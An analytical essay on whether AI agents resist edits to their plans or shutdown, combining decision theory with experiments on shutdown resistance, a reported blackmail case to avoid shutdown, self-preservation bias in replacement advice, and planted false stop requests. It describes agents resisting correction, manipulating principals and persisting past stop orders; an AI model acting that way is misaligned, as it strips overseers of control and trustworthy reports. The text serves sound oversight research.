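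Real agents are also likely to have more than one goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes this objection to arguments that AI systems will resist being shut down. Staying switched on could help with one goal without serving the agent's goals as a whole, which might include respect for people's preferences. The same applies to edits. If the agent also puts a value of 50 on respecting the shopkeeper's decisions, accepting the edit is worth 60 + 50 = 110, against 90 for restoring the old step. If it values respect at only 20, accepting is worth 80 and it has a motive to defend the plan. Knowing that an edit threatens one goal is therefore not enough to predict whether the agent will defend its plan, because the prediction also depends on how much it values its other goals.

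### Heading off an edit

An agent that values whatever the shopkeeper wants has no motive to undo an edit, but it may have a motive to stop the shopkeeper from making one. A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad sets out, explains why. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, an agent that can affect how likely someone is to press its shutdown button, and that prefers what it expects if nobody presses it, will reliably act to make pressing less likely.

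An edit can take the place of the button. Let *g* be the chance of an edit if the agent leaves the shopkeeper alone and *f* the lower chance if it interferes. Let *U* be the value the agent expects without an edit and *P* the value it expects with one. The agent gains by interfering

(*g* − *f*) × (*U* − *P*)

Suppose the shopkeeper has a 50% chance of changing step five, and the agent could reduce this to 10% by describing the gradual switch in misleadingly cheerful terms. The agent expects a 90% chance of giving the shopkeeper what they want if the step stays the same, and a 60% chance if it changes. Interfering therefore raises its chance of success by 0.4 × 30 = 12 percentage points. Even an agent that wants only to satisfy the shopkeeper does better if the shopkeeper's wishes stay easy to satisfy.

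Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results and not about whether it has interfered. An agent that disliked interfering by more than 12 would leave the shopkeeper alone. Thorstad's reply to Thornley begins by distinguishing conditional from unconditional preferences. On a walk, his dog picks up something disgusting and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but once given the command, it prefers to drop it. An agent that has just read the shopkeeper's edit needs a conditional preference like this. That would not solve the problem before the edit, though, since a dog with the same preferences might learn to stay out of earshot.

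A designer could instead try to remove the difference between *U* and *P*. If the agent received a credit of 90 for accepting the edit, the same value it expected without the edit, it would gain nothing by interfering. The credit has to match that expected value, because an agent that received 100 for accepting edits would gain by provoking them.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) develops a method for constructing goals that accept updates. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. In one of the paper's two simulated grid worlds, agents with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the other, which tested whether agents would accept a change of goal, agents with the transformed goal came closest to the intended behaviour, but giving a large reward for updates worked about as well. The paper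 also had language models write code to pass a series of tests. When a model was told that its goal was the transformed version of passing the tests, it stopped trying to avoid shutdown in order to cheat. These settings are small and artificial, and a plan file would be harder because the agent would have to recognise which changes to the file were proper updates.

### Motives that don't depend on the outcome

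Developers often train agents by rewarding them for completed tasks, so agents may acquire a tendency to carry on until they have finished, regardless of how much finishing matters. An agent with this tendency should resist an edit more strongly the closer it is to the end, whereas an agent with a terminal goal should resist more strongly the more the edit puts at risk. If the shopkeeper makes the edit after the agent has moved seven of the eight programs, an agent with a drive to finish might move the last one before responding to the new wording, even if waiting would be just as safe.

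The plan can also contain an instruction to protect it, such as "If anyone changes step five, restore it." An agent that obeys this line defends the plan without having any stake in it. The right response depends on who wrote the line. The shopkeeper may have added it to guard against a careless colleague, in which case it was not meant to apply to the shopkeeper's own edits. If an earlier session wrote it, it has no authority over the shopkeeper. An attacker with access to the folder could add such a line to make a harmful step survive correction. This motive is the easiest to remove because the shopkeeper can delete the line, provided the agent doesn't think it must restore the line too.

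A design mistake could turn reliance on a plan into a motive for the agent to defend it. If the designer uses a stability penalty to discourage needless revisions, and the agent applies it to the shopkeeper's changes as well as its own, every authorised edit counts as a loss that the agent could avoid by undoing the edit. The penalty should therefore cover only revisions that the agent itself chooses.

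Finally, intrinsification might leave an agent attached to switching programs one at a time for its own sake. A designer could distinguish this attachment from a goal behind the plan by changing the odds. If the Sunday switch had a 95% chance of completing the move, an agent that wanted only to complete the move would welcome the edit, while an agent attached to the method would still resist it.

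### Whether a rational agent has to keep its goals

The shopkeeper's edit changed only a means. Suppose the shopkeeper had instead rewritten the aim line so that the agent's task was to move only this year's customers. A session with no memory of the old aim would pursue the new one, and the chance of completing the original task would fall from 0.9 to zero. For the agent that values the original task at 100, the loss would rise from 30 to 90.

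The argument for goal-content integrity is about changes of this kind:

1. An agent has a terminal goal now.
2. If it keeps the goal, it will go on working for it. If its goal changes, it will work for something else.
3. So the goal it has now is more likely to be achieved if the agent keeps it.
4. A rational agent takes the means to its goals, so it will tend to protect them from change.

Bostrom (2012) treats an agent's protection of its goals as one case of his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine the thesis. He finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires, even if chance determined those desires. This bias does not guarantee that any particular agent will protect its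 goals.

In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject step 4 because of what they call the timing problem. As they understand it, instrumental rationality criticises an agent only for failing to take a required means to a goal it has. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. She had not failed to take any means to her goal on Monday, since nobody was offering her cake, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal. They conclude that giving it up was never instrumentally irrational.

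The three philosophers claim that an agent can abandon a goal without violating instrumental rationality. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals.

The wide-scope view, a popular account of instrumental coherence, helps their case. It holds that an agent is incoherent if it intends an end, believes that some means is necessary, and doesn't intend the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to become coherent again: intend the means, drop the end, or drop the belief. Coherence alone therefore permits an agent to drop its end. The entry also presents the objection that the three ways don't seem equally rational, since giving up a belief about what is necessary just to escape incoherence seems worse than either of the others.

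A more direct reply uses another of their examples, slightly simplified. Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. By the timing argument, not pressing the button is perfectly rational, because she paints on day one, while she has the goal, and has no goal to fail on day two. The reply is that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue then, and keeping the goal is a necessary means to that.

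Southan, Ward and Semler had anticipated this. They agree that it is normally irrational to leave yourself without something you will need later, but they make an exception when the thing you will lack is the goal itself, because you will then never fail at a goal you still have. The critic answers that not taking the necessary means is irrational whether or not you fail at the goal. Someone who has a train to catch and doesn't bother to set an alarm is irrational that night, even if the neighbour's dog wakes them in time.

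The dispute turns on which goals an agent uses to value the future. Write *V*ₜ for the goals the agent has on day *t*, and *s*ₜ for the state of the world on that day. An agent could add up the days in either of two ways:

- by its present goals: *V*₁(*s*₁) + *V*₁(*s*₂) + …
- by the goals it will have at the time: *V*₁(*s*₁) + *V*₂(*s*₂) + …

Suppose Marian now values having a blue wall on day two at 10. Judged by her present goals, pressing the button is worth 10 and not pressing it is worth nothing, because the wall would stay unpainted. Judged by the goals she will have on day two, an unpainted wall is a loss only if she still wants it blue. If she would wake up wanting the wall left alone, not pressing the button is as good as pressing it.

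An agent that always valued the future by its later goals would not defend its aim against the shopkeeper, but it would be a poor worker, because it could satisfy those goals by rewriting the aim line to "Do nothing" and then doing nothing. Southan, Ward and Semler say that they don't assume agents reason this way, and that their argument concerns only what counts as a failure of rationality.

I think the reply is right about Marian as most people would imagine her, because she wants the wall to be blue whether or not she still cares about it later. But some goals are conditional on a desire continuing. A person who plans to eat at a Thai restaurant tomorrow usually wants to do so only if they still feel like Thai food. Likewise, an agent's aim could be to move the records for as long as the shopkeeper wants them moved. Dropping that aim when the shopkeeper no longer wants this sets back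 nothing the agent values. The argument for goal-content integrity therefore applies to agents with unconditional goals about the future, and whether an AI agent has such goals depends on how its developers trained it. Training could also produce agents that protect their goals for reasons unrelated to instrumental rationality. Southan, Ward and Semler allow for this, since they dispute only the claim that any rational agent will protect its goals.

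### Whether stability fills the gap

Bratman's norm of stability might seem to give someone who accepts the timing argument a way to criticise Marian. The norm is a default against reopening settled questions, and she violates it if she gives up her intention overnight for no reason. Unlike means-end coherence, it concerns how an agent's intentions at one time relate to those at another, so it doesn't matter that she no longer has the goal when she leaves the wall white.

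But an agent is open to this criticism only if it drops a plan without reason, and an edit from the principal is a reason. The norm also governs only the agent's own reconsidering. Under it, Marian shouldn't reopen the question of the wall, but she doesn't have to stop other people from persuading her to. Pressing the button is closer to Elster's self-binding, which needs the separate justification that her later judgement will be worse. The grounds for the norm also don't support defending the plan when the shopkeeper changes it. One of them is that plans help people coordinate, but an agent that secretly restores step five will be moving programs one by one while the shopkeeper waits for Sunday.

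Bratman's later argument, which appeals to self-governance, comes closest to giving an agent a motive to defend its plan. An agent that valued governing its own conduct over time as an end in itself might experience the shopkeeper's edit as an intrusion, or at least treat it as one. Self-governance would then be a terminal goal that edits threaten, like the original task in the first calculation. A person has a real complaint of this kind when someone else rewrites their plans for their own life. But the shop's agent is planning the shopkeeper's affairs, and like Millgram's battalion commander, it can plan coherently under someone else's orders.

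### Agents that resisted shutdown

Most evidence about defence comes from experiments on shutdown, where the change to the plan is an order to stop. In the best-known experiment, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message told the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got round the shutdown and answered more problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

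Clearer instructions greatly reduced shutdown resistance. When models were asked to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was instructed to comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated the same kind of set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting anything short of immediate compliance as resistance.

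| Version given to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown message with no advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Explicit priority for shutdown over the maths | 100% |
| The same, adding that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the maths is finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The same clear instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. The DeepMind team concluded that the models were trying to complete what they took to be the main task, and that the results gave little evidence of a drive to survive. Some of Gemini's reasoning suggested another explanation. In a third of the runs where it didn't comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle, as it did in 89% of the few failures that remained after an advance warning.

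A critic in the discussion of the DeepMind post thought the model resisted shutdown because it saw that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, not because its instructions were ambiguous. On this view, clear instructions only outweigh that reasoning, and developers can't list in a prompt every harmful act that might help with some task. A member of the team replied that a model might resist either because shutdown would keep it from finishing the particular task it has just received or because training has made it seek to preserve itself in general. The first reason is enough to explain the experiment.

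The narrower explanation is enough to cause concern about written plans. Even without any wish to survive, an agent can see that the Sunday switch makes the original task less likely to succeed. The experiments also suggest a simple precaution: the scaffold's standing instructions could state that the shopkeeper's changes to the plan take priority over completing the original version.

Thorstad gives further reasons for caution about these results. Schlatter and colleagues used only one kind of task, in which resisting shutdown did no significant harm. After clarification, most of the resistance came from one model.

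In the most dramatic case, Claude 4 could read the emails of a fictional company. It learned from them that a supervisor intended to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This was defence by the definitions used for plans, because the model acted to prevent an authorised decision, but it was defending its own operation rather than a plan.

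### A larger test with verified requests

An agent might reasonably doubt that a message telling it to stop is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave agents a tool that checks whether a request carries the operator's signature. They inserted a request to stop at one of ten points in recorded agent sessions and observed what a model did next. Seven models each faced six wordings of the request at all ten points on 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests.

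With the tool available, models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks) and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison with no way to check the request. In another test, they planted a false request in files the agent read during the task, so the right response was to carry on. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

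| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

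When models had no way to check who was telling them to stop, the ones that obeyed most readily were also the easiest to fool. Claude Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of tests without such a check and in none with it, so much of what looks like resistance is doubt about who is asking. In the same way, signed edits to a plan file would let an agent accept the shopkeeper's change and reject an intruder's.

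Verification did not remove every failure. On the developers' sessions, 61% of the responses that failed to stop came after the tool had confirmed the request. A separate model sorted the reasons that agents gave. Agents said they were putting the task first in 12% of the failures on SWE-bench, 22% on Terminal-Bench and 26% on the developers' sessions. Others said they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 confirmed one request and then asked for a delay because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". These stated reasons may not be what produced the behaviour, and agents gave no reason in half of the failures on SWE-bench.

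On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3% of requests near the start of the recording to 1.2% near the end, as expected if agents had a drive to finish. But on Terminal-Bench they peaked around the middle and then fell, so the evidence for such a drive is mixed. With the signature check available, the request announcing that the team had cancelled the task produced the fewest failures in all three collections. This fits an agent that works on the task because somebody wants it done, at least for most models most of the time, since a cancellation removes its reason to continue. An agent with the task as its terminal goal should be no more willing to stop for a cancellation than for any other order.

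Most of these failures were persistence rather than defence. On the two benchmarks, the models that failed to stop usually issued the next command. On the developers' sessions, 70.5% of failures were explicit refusals or requests for delay, which are closer to defence but still leave the operator in charge. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant. Their tests covered only goals given in the prompt, not goals a model might have acquired in training.

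### Biased advice and excessive compliance

An agent can also defend its position by arguing for it. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model answered 1,000 questions twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted the cases in which a model recommended keeping the old system when playing that system, but recommended replacing it when playing the new one.

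Thirteen of the models did this in more than 40% of cases. The rate was 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the role of the old system, models invented switching costs that they dismissed as negligible in the other role. The bias was strongest when the new system was better by less than two percentage points, which made either answer easy to justify. More reasoning reduced the bias. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot.

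A model that received a role in its prompt may have just argued for its side, and its advice had no consequences for any system. So the results are weak evidence of a motive to survive. But they show how an agent might resist an edit while appearing to respect it. The shop's agent is entitled to warn the shopkeeper about Sunday night, but if it exaggerates the risk because it wrote the old step, the shopkeeper decides based on distorted information. A designer could test for this by showing the agent both versions of step five, telling it in some runs that it wrote the old one and in others that it wrote the new one. Its estimate of the risk should be the same either way.

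Training an agent never to resist would create the opposite problem. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents 365 tasks in which an agent's work was correct and verified, and a later message falsely blamed the agent for a failure. Agents that accepted the blame sometimes damaged correct work while trying to repair it. If someone wrongly told the shop's agent that its copying script had lost records, the agent should investigate before rewriting the script. Asking for evidence is not defending the plan, because the agent has not yet received a decision to change it.

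### Plan files have not been tested

Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent defends a plan file against its principal. The models in Menon and colleagues' goal-reversal test could not restore the old prompt, and the web agents that Zou and colleagues interrupted could not block the user's messages. Web agents that failed both with and without a user's added requirement tended to write more after receiving it, which looks like an unsuccessful attempt to adapt. An agent defending the original request would more likely have carried on as before.

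To test this properly, researchers would give the agent permission to write to the plan file, make a signed edit to one step, and let the agent continue. They could then vary one thing at a time: how much the edit sets back the original aim, how close the agent is to finishing, whether the file contains an instruction to protect the plan, and whether the standing instructions give the principal's edits priority. They would also have to log every change to the file, because an agent that restored the old wording might report only that it had completed the plan, just as an agent that never noticed the edit would.
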